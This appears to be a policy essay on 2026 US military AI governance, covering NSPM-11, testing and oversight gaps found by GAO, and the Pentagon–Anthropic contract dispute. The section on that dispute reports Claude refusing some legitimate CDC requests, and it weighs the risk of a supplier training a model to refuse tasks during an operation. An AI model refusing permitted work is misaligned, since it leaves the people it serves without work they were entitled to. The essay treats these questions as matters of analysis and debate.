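Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) describes the memorandum as a shift from governance first to speed first. The memorandum does emphasise speed, but its assurance pillar still requires agencies to test. The timetable is more revealing, because the first demonstrations of new AI projects were due almost three months before the standard test methods. Hegseth's January memo called for first demonstrations of his seven "pace-setting projects", including AI agents for battle management, within six months, by 9 July. Under NSPM-11, officials had 120 days, until 3 October, to submit standard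 methods for testing national-security AI. The projects could use older test guidance in the meantime.

NSPM-11 defines controllability as the ability to monitor how a system runs and what results it produces, and to "take corrective action as needed". Directive 3000.09 covers human judgment over the use of force, which normally has to come before force is used. A system that struck the wrong building could still meet the NSPM-11 definition if an engineer then corrected the fault. The definition does not require a person to do the monitoring or set a time limit for the correction. It could still support a strict standard if the new testing methods specify who monitors the system and how quickly they must be able to intervene.

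The accountability pillar mostly concerns Americans' speech, privacy and constitutional rights. The memorandum's statement of purpose lists precise operations that minimise harm to foreign civilians as one of the benefits of AI, but the policy section gives those civilians no protection beyond the general duty to obey the law.

NSPM-11 also cancelled NSM-25 "and associated guidance". On a plain reading, this removed the lists of prohibited and high-impact uses. Officials had 90 days to write a new governance policy, with requirements as close as appropriate to those for civilian agencies, and to issue a classified annex. Either document could restore some of the old limits, but people outside the government could not check the annex.

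The same 90-day deadline, 3 September, applied to a revision of Directive 3000.09. The law firm Crowell & Moring's client alert *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement* (2026) said the revision could radically change the American approach to AI-enabled warfare. No revised directive appears to have become public by early December 2026, so the 2023 text presumably still applies. If the directive had been revised, Congress would probably know, because a 2023 statute requires the Secretary to notify the defence committees within 30 days after changing it. Legislators would not get a chance to object before the change.

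### The rule on nuclear weapons

The 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, a Pentagon statement of nuclear policy, committed the United States to keeping a human "in the loop" for all actions critical to informing and carrying out a president's decision to start or end the use of nuclear weapons. The 2024 framework prohibited agencies from removing that human. In November 2024 Biden and President Xi Jinping of China affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Congress wrote a similar principle into the annual defence act that December.

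The word "informing" extends the rule to the officers who tell the president that missiles are coming, as well as those who pass on the order to fire. AI can still sort the radar data, as long as a person stays involved in the steps that matter. The rule does not specify how much time that person must have or what evidence they must see. An officer with two minutes to confirm a warning from software would satisfy the rule's wording, though possibly not its purpose.

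NSPM-11 does not mention nuclear weapons. By cancelling the 2024 framework, it removed the most specific public prohibition, unless the classified annex restores it. The statute remains in force, because a president cannot repeal an act of Congress by memorandum, but it is a statement of policy about what AI "should not" compromise and carries no penalty. None of this is evidence that the administration wants a machine to order a nuclear strike, and military procedures may well still require human action at every step. But the public commitment is weaker than it was in 2024, and ordering a nuclear strike is the one use of AI for which almost nobody argues that speed is worth the risk.

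### When a refusal needs a signature

The rules shift the burden of proof most clearly for weapons that shoot down or jam drones. On 28 September 2026, Hegseth ordered officials who approve the use of these weapons to treat any delay as an operational risk (Vincent, 2026, *Hegseth issues new directive to hasten U.S. military’s counter-drone pursuits*). An official who rejects a request must sign an explanation and send it to the Pentagon's counter-drone task force. If an approver does not answer within 30 days, the requester notifies the Secretary's office. Each obstacle in the process must have a named owner and a deadline.

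Other parts of the memo shorten the checks. Legal reviews should take ten days once lawyers have the information they need, according to ExecutiveGov, and a service may not repeat a safety review for the same system and use unless something material has changed. If tests indicate low or manageable risk, approvers must give interim permission while the paperwork continues. Commanders must still weigh the danger of using the weapon against the danger of waiting. The memo does not authorise anyone to break the law or compromise safety, according to the Pentagon's announcement, reprinted in The St. Kitts Nevis Observer as *Department of War Accelerates Counter-UAS Employment to Defend American Airspace Sovereignty*.

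Vincent reports that a corrected version dated 5 November tells officials to record each delay or denial as a "risk of inaction". It also removes a deputy general counsel who was to help coordinate reviews before fielding, and routes finished legal reviews through the task force's own legal adviser. The Pentagon did not immediately explain why. The Office of the General Counsel still receives the reviews, so the change may be only administrative, but the task force's adviser works for people whose job is to field the weapons quickly.

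The memo fixes an imbalance. An official who approves a faulty jammer may face an inquiry, while one who lets a request sit for a year usually faces no consequences. Signed refusals make both kinds of mistake visible. They may also discourage good refusals, because a busy safety officer can avoid writing an explanation by approving the request. It would be fairer to require a short signed explanation for approvals too.

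Some recent rules favour speed, but the Pentagon's rule on AI-written code keeps the burden of proof on the people who want to use the AI. Since September, developers have had to treat such code as "unverified input" and review it about as rigorously as code that people write, MeriTalk reports. They remain accountable for the result and must record which models they used.

Congress may move testing closer to the users. A Senate bill would create a robotics command with its own budget and the authority to run operational tests, according to the National Law Review. The command resembles the Autonomous Warfare Command that Hegseth announced in September, which is due to begin initial operations by 1 October 2027. A command that both promotes and tests drones would learn quickly from its failures, but it would also have a reason to play them down.

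### The case that delay is the larger risk

People who want faster adoption argue that caution can also lead to deaths, and that the older rules ignored this. Safety files rarely include the casualties caused by delay. If a drone kills soldiers at a base while a request for a jammer waits for a radio frequency, no test report records those deaths. Lt. Col. Adam Scher, the spokesman for the counter-drone task force, told Vincent that the task force would not accept "a slow-moving bureaucracy when faced with a fast-moving threat".

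*Defining Autonomy*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington, points out that most drones become useless when an enemy jams the radio link to their operators, so a force that insists on a human at the controls may have no working drones in a serious war. It adds that nobody has yet fielded a drone that can handle a whole mission alone, though Russia has come closest. Gen. Dan Caine, the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs, expects autonomous weapons to be a "key and essential part of everything we do", according to Defense One's *Autonomous weapons will be 'key part' of US warfare* (2026).

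Rivalry with China and Russia adds pressure to move quickly. In 2019, a bipartisan commission set up by Congress urged the armed forces not to let debates over ethics and human control "paralyze AI development", as Breaking Defense (2019) reported. Hegseth likewise says that "speed wins". The White House also makes the moral claim that competitors use military AI with little regard for human oversight or civil liberties. If that is true, American restraint might leave the technology to people who care less about its victims.

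Supporters of speed also think the forces learn more from using a system than from testing it on a range. The January memo calls for feedback from operators "within days not years" and describes failure as speeding up learning. A year-long test is less useful for frontier models, because the supplier may have replaced the model twice by the time testers finish.

These arguments are persuasive for jammers, translation tools and supply software, where mistakes are usually small or reversible and the user soon notices them. They are weaker for targeting. If software marks a family's house as a command post and a missile destroys it, the operator may see a successful strike on the screen and never learn of the mistake, because the people who know about it are dead or have no way to report it. Competition with China is a good reason to adopt AI, but it only weakly supports skipping a two-month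 test, because a tool that fails in the first week of a war also causes delays.

### What critics reply

Human Rights Watch's objection applies to both the old and new rules. A review by three officials can improve a weapon, but it cannot settle who is responsible when a machine chooses a target no human would have chosen. Directive 3000.09 and NSPM-11 both make commanders answerable, which helps if a commander ignored a warning but is less useful if the commander followed every rule and could not have predicted the error.

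The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil-liberties group, focuses on people in the United States. In *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), it accuses the administration of paying "lip service" to constitutional rights. NSPM-11's closing provisions lend this some support. They state that the memorandum creates no legally enforceable rights against the government, so citizens cannot sue an agency simply for breaking it. This clause is standard in presidential memoranda, and citizens can still sue under the Constitution and ordinary statutes, though they would first have to find out that they had been surveilled.

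Other critics want Congress to set a minimum decision time in law. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) proposes giving a human at least five seconds to decide before an autonomous system uses lethal force. Commanders could waive the rule, and urgent defensive systems would be exempt. The advocacy group argues that with less time, a human operator may approve strikes without really reviewing them. Five seconds for each of 1,000 targets adds up to about 83 minutes of one reviewer's time, which is little for a staff planning a day of strikes.

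Five seconds is enough time to notice a playground beside the target, but not to ask whether the intelligence is a year old. Staffs might also come to treat the minimum as the normal time. Still, compliance with the proposal would be easier to check than compliance with "appropriate levels of human judgment", because an inspector could tell from a log whether a unit had obeyed it.

### Rules and what people do with them

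These documents don't show that anyone follows them. Czyz's auditors found that some programmes had not matched their requirements to the 2021 tenets, even after five years. Like the tenets, Hegseth's January strategy is only a memo, but it comes with deadlines, monthly reports and a threat to budgets, so it will probably change behaviour more than the tenets did.

Directive 3000.09 is harder to judge from outside because it does not require the Pentagon to publish which weapons went through senior review, which ones officials rejected, or when the Deputy Secretary granted a waiver. If few weapons have gone through review, developers may be avoiding full autonomy, designing weapons to fit the exemptions, or describing autonomous weapons as semi-autonomous. The January memo likewise does not require the Barrier Removal Board to publish what it waives, and that list would reveal more about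 the Pentagon's risk tolerance than the memo's sentence about imperfect alignment.

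## What auditors found about oversight in practice

GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, an audit published on 14 October 2026, provides the fullest public evidence on whether Pentagon AI projects follow the department's own guidance. Senators asked for it in a 2024 report on their draft of the defence act for 2025. The audit covers "Responsible AI", which is the department's name for its ethical principles, the 2021 tenets and the work of putting both into practice.

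In February 2026, a month after Hegseth told the department to become "AI-first", officials told GAO that the department had reported 378 "use cases", meaning specific settings in which it uses AI. They thought the real total was probably higher, according to EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026).

### Ten projects out of 378

GAO selected ten parts of the department, including military services and defence agencies, and surveyed each about one AI project between 12 June and 14 August 2025. *Пентагон намерен внедрить ИИ в бронетехнику и морские беспилотники*, an article on the audit in the Russian newspaper Argumenty i Fakty, describes several of these projects, all for combat or intelligence. The Army wants its XM30 infantry fighting vehicle to have sensors that spot and track enemy drones. The Navy is putting automatic target recognition on uncrewed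 vessels. The Marine Corps is testing a network of AI agents (programs that carry out tasks in several steps) to help small units make decisions when they lose contact with headquarters.

| Subject of the question | Answers from the ten offices |
|---|---|
| Risks in using the system in operations | 6 had identified some, 4 had not |
| Continuous monitoring after fielding | 7 expected it, 3 did not know |
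| Requirements that reflect the tenets | 4 said theirs did not |
| Oversight bodies | 9 had set one up in guidance or begun to |
| Oversight activities | 7 had taken steps to start them |

News reports differ on the third row. KJZZ reports that the four projects' requirements "weren't aligned" with the tenets, while EconoTimes makes the stronger claim that none of their requirements matched. Either way, the mismatch matters because testers check a system against the project's requirements, which list what the system must do. If the requirements leave out real-time monitoring, testers have little reason to find out whether anyone can monitor the system.

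Any tool that identifies targets in battle has operational risks, so the six offices that found some were doing their job. The four that had found none are more worrying, unless their projects had barely begun. Alissa Czyz, who directed the audit, said that some of the ten were at an early stage, which may also explain some of the "don't know" answers about monitoring. But monitoring needs staff and data links, and an office that waits until fielding to plan for it may find that nobody budgeted for either.

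### What ten self-reports can support

GAO warned that ten cases cannot show how common these gaps are across the department. Even a random sample of ten would give only a rough estimate. If four of the ten projects had a gap, the usual 95 per cent confidence interval for the whole department would run from about 12 to 74 per cent, or roughly 46 to 279 of the 378 projects. GAO did not choose its cases at random, so the true figure could be outside even that range.

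The survey is much better evidence that the gaps exist. In the summer of 2025, four years after the tenets appeared, at least three offices building military AI did not know whether anyone would keep checking its output once troops were using it. Officials gain nothing by admitting this to an auditor, so they are probably telling the truth. The answers from the seven offices that expected monitoring deserve less trust, because each office was describing a plan for its own project.

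The survey also closed five months before the January 2026 strategy memo, so it can't show whether Hegseth's push for speed made oversight worse. Some of the gaps probably date from the Biden administration. GAO could find out by asking the same ten offices the same questions again.

### Three staff and a council that stopped meeting

The Responsible AI Division, a small team under the chief digital and AI officer, is supposed to help projects apply the tenets. By February 2026 it had filled three of its ten authorised posts, or one person for every 126 reported projects. Officials told GAO they were unlikely to fill the rest while the office was restructuring. In August 2025 the department had moved the chief digital and AI officer's reporting line from the Deputy Secretary to the undersecretary for research and engineering, who also chairs the drive to remove barriers.

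The department's 2022 plan for Responsible AI contained 64 lines of effort, such as building tools and training staff. By April 2026, the department had not finished 29 of them. At its average pace since 2022, it would need about three more years to complete the rest.

The Responsible AI Working Council, where parts of the department compare problems, did not meet between late 2024 and August 2025. Officials gave a reasonable explanation: the division was writing guidance on generative AI and helping with risk management across the government. But four parts of the department said they had problems during the gap that more collaboration could have eased, according to Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (2026). The council could, for example, resolve cases where offices interpret the same guidance differently.

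GAO recommended that the chief digital and AI officer give the council a charter that sets its duties and how often it meets, and deal with the division's staffing needs. The Pentagon agreed to both recommendations but had carried out neither by 22 October, only eight days after the audit came out.

The Pentagon's record on older advice is a better guide to what it will do. In 2023 GAO recommended that the department put someone in charge of defining and identifying its AI workforce and set a timetable for the work. That recommendation is still open, as is another on who does what when offices collaborate on AI, according to ExecutiveGov's *GAO Urges Pentagon to Fix Responsible AI Council, Staffing*. GAO cannot order the department to act, so it has now suggested that Congress consider doing so.

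### Fewer people to test weapons

To save money, Hegseth ordered cuts in May 2025 to the office of the independent Director of Operational Test and Evaluation. The office lost about 74 per cent of its staff and nearly 80 per cent of its budget, according to Military Times' *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (2026).

*Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (Scanlon, 2026) reports GAO's findings that the office was cut from 126 civilian posts to 30, while the list of programmes it oversees shrank from 265 to 173. Its workload therefore rose from about two programmes per civilian post to nearly six. GAO also found that weapons were reaching the forces with "undocumented shortfalls" in how well they work and survive attack.

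The word "undocumented" matters because cutting testers leaves commanders knowing less about a weapon's faults, even though it doesn't make the weapon worse. In the earlier model, p0 stays the same while the official's estimate of it becomes a guess. The services still run their own tests, so the 92 programmes that left the list may still get tested, but they are no longer scrutinised by an office with no stake in fielding them. According to Scanlon, Hegseth believes the department should accept more risk when it acquires weapons.

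In 2026 the office also removed its reports from public view. The law requires it to put its annual reports to Congress online, but readers now need a Pentagon identity card to open them, including those that had been public for years. A defence official said that foreign adversaries could use AI to build detailed profiles of American weaknesses from the reports. That is a real danger for new reports but a poor reason to hide old ones, which any serious adversary will already have copied.

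### Lawyers and civilian-harm staff

The changes to legal advice began in February 2025, when Hegseth dismissed the senior uniformed lawyers of the Army and the Air Force and said he did not want lawyers to be roadblocks to the president's orders. Their successors have the same legal duties, but lawyers who saw the dismissals may hesitate before telling a commander that a strike is unlawful.

The Pentagon built up a programme to reduce civilian harm after a drone strike in Kabul killed ten civilians in August 2021. Its staff train commanders, study past strikes and help units avoid places such as schools and hospitals. They are also the people best placed to tell whether a targeting tool keeps making the same mistake about civilians. In March 2025 American newspapers reported that the department planned to close both the office that ran this work and a related centre. Congress had required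 the centre by law, so the department can shrink it but cannot abolish it unless Congress passes a new law.

The department lost more than 78,000 civilian employees in 2025, about 10 per cent of the total, against a goal of 5 to 8 per cent. Federal law requires the Secretary to analyse the effects before cutting planned civilian staffing. GAO found that some parts of the department had not done this consistently, according to MeriTalk's *GAO: DOD Cut Civilian Workforce Without Consistent Impact Analysis*. Many of those who left resigned voluntarily or were never replaced because of a hiring freeze, so offices lost people whether or not anyone else could do their work.

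### Removing barriers without adding evaluators

In *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System*, Kane and Chaudhry (2026) say they think many of the Pentagon's barriers to AI were long overdue for removal. But they criticise the department for removing them without also hiring evaluators, writing policy and building the infrastructure for testing.

Frontier models need repeated testing because their suppliers keep changing them. In May 2026 the Pentagon went from one frontier supplier on its most highly classified networks to eight. At a hypothetical rate of one new model per supplier every three months, evaluators would have 32 models a year to assess, with a target of getting each to the forces within 30 days. Kane and Chaudhry say that the department has not expanded its evaluation staff, infrastructure or legal capacity to match. They add that NSPM-11 requires assurance but does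 not name an office to provide it or direct money to it.

They also cite a 2025 benchmark on which frontier models made up answers to between 27 and 85 per cent of short factual questions. Today's models probably do better, but the range shows how much models can differ, so a commander can't assume that a new model is as reliable as the one it replaced.

Kane and Chaudhry warn that operators will defer too much to a fluent model, a form of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation when other evidence should overrule it. They also warn that operators will stop using a model they do not trust. Both predictions can be true, because if nobody has measured where a model fails, one officer may believe everything it produces and another may ignore it, both without good reason.

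The department also missed its July 2026 deadline for the first demonstrations of Hegseth's pace-setting projects. By mid-August it had not commented on their status, according to Kane and Chaudhry. A shortage of evaluators may not be the reason, because seven projects in six months was ambitious and some progress may be secret. But officials had been able to waive non-statutory requirements since January, so the missed deadline suggests that waivers alone do not produce working systems on time.

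GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (April 2026) found that Pentagon policy did not require staff to collect lessons from AI purchases, including lessons about testing. One office could therefore buy a model without hearing that another had found a serious flaw in it.

### The case that the old process was too slow

The auditors' evidence supports Hegseth's complaint that the department works in "staffing and committee cycles measured in months and years". The department spent almost four years on its plan for Responsible AI and left nearly half of it unfinished. The DoD Inspector General, the department's internal watchdog, found that in June 2024, about two years after the chief digital and AI officer's office opened, two of the documents meant to define the officer's role were still drafts. The department has since issued the directive that gives the office its charter, but taking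 years to write down who is responsible for AI does not make an organisation safer.

Owen Daniels, of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, told Military Times that responsible AI should count as the same thing as "operationally effective AI". GAO similarly argues that better staffing would help the department adopt AI faster. This reasoning is right about reliability, because a tool that mistakes fuel trucks for missile launchers is both useless and dangerous, but it is less convincing about surveillance, where software can work perfectly and still do harm.

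The dispute would be easier to settle if the department published how long a tool spends waiting for approval and how long it spends in trials. Suppose approval takes twelve months, ten of them in queues for signatures and two in trials. Removing the queues would save ten months and lose no information about the tool, whereas removing the trials would lose nearly all of that information to save two months. Hegseth's waivers could mostly cut queues, which would be an improvement, but his cuts to the test office reduce the capacity to check the trials.

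### A command that tests its own drones

The Autonomous Warfare Command will make this question more urgent. Owen West, a former Marine and energy trader, and Max Strasiser, a Navy SEAL, lead Project Agincourt, the team setting up the command, and report directly to Hegseth. According to Vincent, their 30 November memo gives the team until 4 December 2026 to direct the services on career fields for robotics, and until 7 January 2027 to send the President the Pentagon's choice of commander. The command is due to begin initial operations less than nine months later, on 1 October 2027.

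The order on career fields fits Rosen's theory that lasting change depends on promotion. If young officers can build a career in robotics, the command is more likely to outlast Hegseth. West and Strasiser define the command's mission as building drones quickly, cheaply and in large numbers, and "winning the cost exchange", which means making an enemy spend more than the United States does.

At present, a service's operational testers are separate from the office that buys the weapon, and the Pentagon's test director oversees the programmes on his list. The Senate proposal would move this testing inside a robotics command with its own operational test authority. Whether the tests stayed independent would depend on whom the testers answered to. If a group of drones worked well except when an enemy jammed their satellite navigation, for example, a commander with an October deadline could schedule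 a trial without jamming, report truthfully that the drones passed, and field them. The first unit to meet a jammer would then discover the fault.

In-house testers would also have an advantage, because they would work beside the operators. They might discover the jamming problem within a week and have engineers fix it the next. Congress could keep this benefit by letting the command run its own trials while giving the independent director the raw data and the right to repeat any trial. But with 30 civilian posts and 173 programmes already on the list, the director could not use that right often.

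Even if Congress passes nothing, many of the command's drones may be cheap enough to fall outside the laws on testing major weapons. The military could then field them in large numbers without involving an independent tester.

### What Congress has asked for

The defence act for 2026 supported faster adoption of AI, but it also required the Pentagon to form a team to assess AI models and write a common framework for assessing them by June 2027. If the team meets that deadline, the Autonomous Warfare Command will have four months to apply the framework before the command starts operating.

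Most of the recent pressure has come from legislators who could not compel answers. Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Donald Norcross wrote to Hegseth in August 2026 about the missing test reports. In September, Senators Jack Reed, Mark Warner and Chris Coons wrote of "growing concern" that agencies had put AI adoption and experimentation ahead of effective governance. All five are Democrats, and their party was then in the minority in both chambers. Don Bacon, a Republican representative, also raised concerns, saying at a hearing in May 2025 that the department had plenty of leaders but was often unclear about which of them was responsible for what.

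Congress also relies on the reports it orders from the Pentagon. According to Fortune (2026), their number grew from about 500 in 2000 to about 1,400 in 2020. Emil Michael, the undersecretary for research and engineering, said AI can now draft in five hours a report that would have taken staff 200 hours. But an official who spends weeks writing a report may notice that the figures don't add up or that a test never took place. A model that summarises the office's papers will probably repeat whatever they contain. Legislators could guard against this by requiring a named official to certify the facts in each report.

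## The contract dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic

Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, has spent most of 2026 in a public dispute with the Pentagon over who decides what a commercial model may do in war. The dispute is better documented than most defence contracts because both sides had to submit their papers to the courts. Judge Rita Lin set out the main facts, most of them undisputed, in the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California.

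### A contract with two exclusions

American defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. Anthropic received a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 the office of the chief digital and AI officer awarded it a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. By then national-security staff had their own version, Claude Gov, on looser terms than the commercial product. They could use it for foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations. But the terms always excluded lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

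Anthropic cannot see what Pentagon users type into Claude Gov and has no technical means of enforcing these exclusions.

In autumn 2025 the two sides discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, a Pentagon AI platform. The Pentagon asked Anthropic to accept what became known as an "any lawful use" clause, under which a supplier may not forbid any legal use of its AI. Anthropic gave up most of its remaining restrictions but kept the two exclusions. From December, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, exchanged draft wording by email with Emil Michael, the undersecretary for research and engineering. Hegseth's January 2026 strategy memo made the clause compulsory in every Pentagon contract for AI services. Amodei also argued his side in public, in a long essay that month and a newspaper interview in February.

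### Ten days in February and March

On 24 February Hegseth met Amodei. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns "understandable", but he told Anthropic to accept all lawful uses by 5 p.m. on 27 February. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, a label for suppliers that might compromise military systems. He might instead use the Defense Production Act to compel the company to provide Claude without the restrictions. The threats are hard to reconcile, because the Pentagon would be rejecting Claude as a security risk under one and demanding it as essential under the other.

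Amodei refused in a public statement on 26 February. The next afternoon President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, giving the Pentagon and others six months to phase it out. A little over an hour later Hegseth announced the designation on social media and added that no company doing business with the armed forces could conduct "any commercial activity" with Anthropic. Taken literally, this rule would have stopped a company that sold boots to the Army from using Claude to write its advertisements.

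The paperwork came afterwards. Michael wrote a four-page risk memo dated 2 March, Hegseth signed the formal determination on 3 March, and Anthropic received a letter on 4 March. According to the law firm Mayer Brown (2026), the letter was much narrower than the post and covered only the Pentagon's own procurements. On the morning the letter arrived, Michael emailed Amodei about the latest draft contract: "I think we are very close here." The next day, the Pentagon's chief information officer told staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days.

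Michael's memo was the only analysis behind the designation, although Pentagon regulations also call for a risk assessment by the undersecretary for intelligence. Michael probably knew Anthropic better than anyone else at the Pentagon. But he had been negotiating with the company for three months, and his memo treated its conduct in the talks and in the press as evidence of risk. It would have been better for someone outside the negotiation to assess the risk.

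### Two laws and two courts

Hegseth relied on two statutes. Section 3252 of Title 10 grew out of Congress's concern in 2010 that foreign-made parts could give enemies access to military computers. The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 (FASCSA) gives agencies a similar power to exclude suppliers. Anthropic challenged both designations on 9 March, in a federal district court in California and in the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington.

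The courts disagreed from the start. On 26 March Lin suspended the president's order, Hegseth's announcement and the designation under Section 3252, but did not require the Pentagon to use Claude. On 8 April the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the FASCSA designation. The court weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against having courts manage how the Pentagon obtained AI in wartime, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

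Lin ruled almost entirely for Anthropic in her final decision on 27 August. The D.C. Circuit ruled two to one for the Pentagon on 25 September.

| Question | California, 27 August (Section 3252) | D.C. Circuit, 25 September (FASCSA) |
|---|---|---|
| Who can pose the risk? | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| Must the supplier mean harm? | Yes | No |
| Did the skipped procedures matter? | Yes | No, the error was harmless |
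| What prompted the Pentagon? | Anthropic's public criticism | Anthropic's refusal of a contract term |
| Result | Designation unlawful, permanent injunction | Exclusion upheld |

The first two rows show how Anthropic could win one case and lose the other on much the same facts. According to Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA*, the D.C. Circuit distinguished Lin's reading of Section 3252 without rejecting it, because FASCSA defines a supply-chain risk more broadly. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) explains that Judge Karen Henderson, who dissented, thought FASCSA also required malicious intent.

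The disagreement between Lin and the appeals court's majority about motive is harder to explain away. Lin pointed to the language of the posts ("a master class in arrogance"), to Michael's complaint that Anthropic had become "increasingly hostile" in the press, and to the fact that nobody at the Pentagon had raised a supply-chain risk until the dispute became public. The majority concluded that Anthropic's advocacy had nothing to do with the Pentagon's decision.

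The timing does not show which explanation is right, because Anthropic refused the term and criticised it in the same statement. Hegseth's threat on 24 February supports the majority's view, since he made the designation depend on whether the company accepted the clause. But a refusal alone does not explain why he tried to stop boot-makers from buying Claude. Both motives were probably present. The contract term seems to have started the dispute, and the public argument probably made the punishment harsher.

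### Could Anthropic switch Claude off?

In the California case, the government stopped defending the warning in Michael's memo that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour "in the middle of ongoing warfighting operations". Once deployed, a Claude model does not change and Anthropic cannot access it. An update means replacing the whole model after the Pentagon has tested the new one. The government also conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model, and saw its lack of trust in Anthropic as the difference.

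A narrower concern remained, that Anthropic, which trains each model before delivery, could in principle train one to refuse certain tasks. A commander might discover the refusal halfway through an operation. The D.C. Circuit thought this risk was enough, even if Anthropic had no access to the model after delivery.

Two incidents supported the Pentagon's case. In 2025 Claude refused some requests from researchers at the federal Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. The agency was using the commercial model, and Anthropic worked with the government to fix the problem. In the other, an unnamed Anthropic executive questioned the use of Claude in a military operation when talking to a software vendor. According to Steptoe, Anthropic asserted that a potential operation would break its terms. Lin found that the record did not show what the executive's concern was, and that Amodei had told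 the Pentagon that Anthropic had no objection.

These incidents show that a model can refuse legitimate work, but they are weak evidence that Anthropic would sabotage an operation. Testing is the obvious protection against unexpected refusals from any supplier's model. The Pentagon has too few evaluators, so its worry about hidden behaviour should apply to every model it buys.

### The Pentagon's case for deciding alone

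The Pentagon's best argument rests on civilian control. Nobody elected Amodei, and if a supplier can forbid a lawful operation, a private company has taken over part of a decision that belongs to elected government. Feaver's idea that civilian leaders have a right to be wrong supports much the same conclusion, because a company that thinks a lawful policy is foolish has no more right to overrule it than a general does.

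The practical argument is that the military may not have time to ask a supplier for permission. Michael said in a court declaration that, at a meeting in December 2025, Anthropic's leaders told the Pentagon it would have to call the company in real time for an exception to one of its exclusions. If drones were approaching a base and the crew was unsure whether using Claude to direct the defences counted as autonomous warfare, they couldn't wait for a lawyer in San Francisco to decide. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (2026), Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank aligned with Trump, similarly objects to the uncertainty created when a supplier "reserves control over lawful military uses of its technology".

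Michael extended the argument to contractors in a CNBC interview on 20 November, quoted in Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). He said that Anthropic's terms ruled out battlefield management and weapons development, and asked who was in the Pentagon's supply chain "besides weapons developers". According to the California record, the Pentagon's own terms kept only the two exclusions, so he may have had the stricter commercial terms in mind. If those terms bind contractors, he has a real problem, though better contract wording might solve it.

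All this is a strong case for the Pentagon to buy from someone else. Amodei had offered to help it switch, and Lin accepted that it could choose any supplier it liked. The same reasons give much weaker support to the president's order that civilian agencies with no part in military operations also stop using Claude.

### Anthropic's case for refusing

On weapons, Anthropic argues that a maker knows where its product fails. Amodei told Michael that the proposed limits came from the company's understanding of how its models behave, including their "edge cases, and failure modes", and that it was not second-guessing how the Pentagon ran operations. A company that makes helicopter engines would likewise refuse to certify one as safe at a temperature at which it had seen the blades crack, even if the law allowed the flight.

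Anthropic's main concern about surveillance was that AI makes possible forms of it that existing law "was not written to address", though it also warned that Claude might collect more about Americans than its users intended. If an agency can lawfully obtain location records, purchase histories and public posts, a person could combine them for a few suspects, but a model might do so for everyone in a city. That might not break existing laws, which legislators wrote when surveillance on this scale was impossible.

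Anthropic's objection to autonomous weapons should weaken as models become more reliable, but its objection to surveillance should grow stronger, because more capable models would build better profiles of people.

Sean Parnell, the Pentagon's spokesman, said in February that the department had "no interest" in mass surveillance of Americans, which he called illegal, or in autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement, according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*. If so, the exclusions would have prevented little that the Pentagon wanted to do. The Pentagon answers that it objects to them on principle, even if it has no interest in those uses.

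But the meaning of "lawful" can change, and the government can change much of it on its own, as it did when NSPM-11 cancelled the 2024 list of prohibited uses. A supplier that accepts the clause today also accepts whatever later rules permit. Anthropic's argument is most persuasive on this point, though it is an argument for better laws. A company's terms of service are a poor substitute for them, because the company can change its terms too and citizens have no vote on them.

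### Who took a public side

Few of the people who publicly backed Anthropic were still in government. In March, a group of former service secretaries and retired senior officers asked the D.C. Circuit to hear their views in support of the company. The docket lists the main version of their brief, filed in April, under the former secretaries alone. Leon Panetta, a former Defense Secretary and CIA director, also filed in support, as did 149 former judges and a group of employees of Anthropic's rivals OpenAI and Google. In all, outside groups filed 15 briefs for the company on 22 April, and Thayer filed one for the Pentagon the next day.

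Seventeen former national-security officials added their support on 20 October, including Avril Haines, a former Director of National Intelligence, and two former national security advisers, Jake Sullivan and Susan Rice. They wrote that "the designation decision came first, with rationales supplied after the fact", according to MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*. The dates support this claim. They also warned that AI companies would stop building safeguards if any safeguard the Pentagon disliked could lead to a designation.

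The group includes people from administrations of both parties, but Haines, Sullivan and Rice all served Democratic presidents. We also cannot infer officers' views from the count of 15 briefs to one, because people who are angry about a decision have more reason to file than people who are content with it, and serving officers are not free to take part.

### What other suppliers accepted

Hegseth told Amodei on 24 February that he had many other vendors who had never raised such concerns. On 27 February, hours after the Pentagon cut ties with Anthropic, OpenAI announced its own deal with the department, which reportedly included a "safety layer". Amodei called this "safety theater" in a leaked memo to his staff.

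On 1 May the Pentagon cleared a wider group of suppliers for its classified networks. Reports differed on whether there were seven companies or eight. Eight is the better figure, because Kane and Chaudhry still gave it in their review months later. If officials followed the January memo, all eight accepted the "any lawful use" clause.

A supplier can sign the clause and still deliver a model trained to refuse some requests. But under the D.C. Circuit's reasoning, the Pentagon could treat such training as a supply-chain risk too. The National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation and Endorses Broad Interpretation* notes that the ruling could turn a law usually associated with hostile suppliers into one that agencies can use against American companies.

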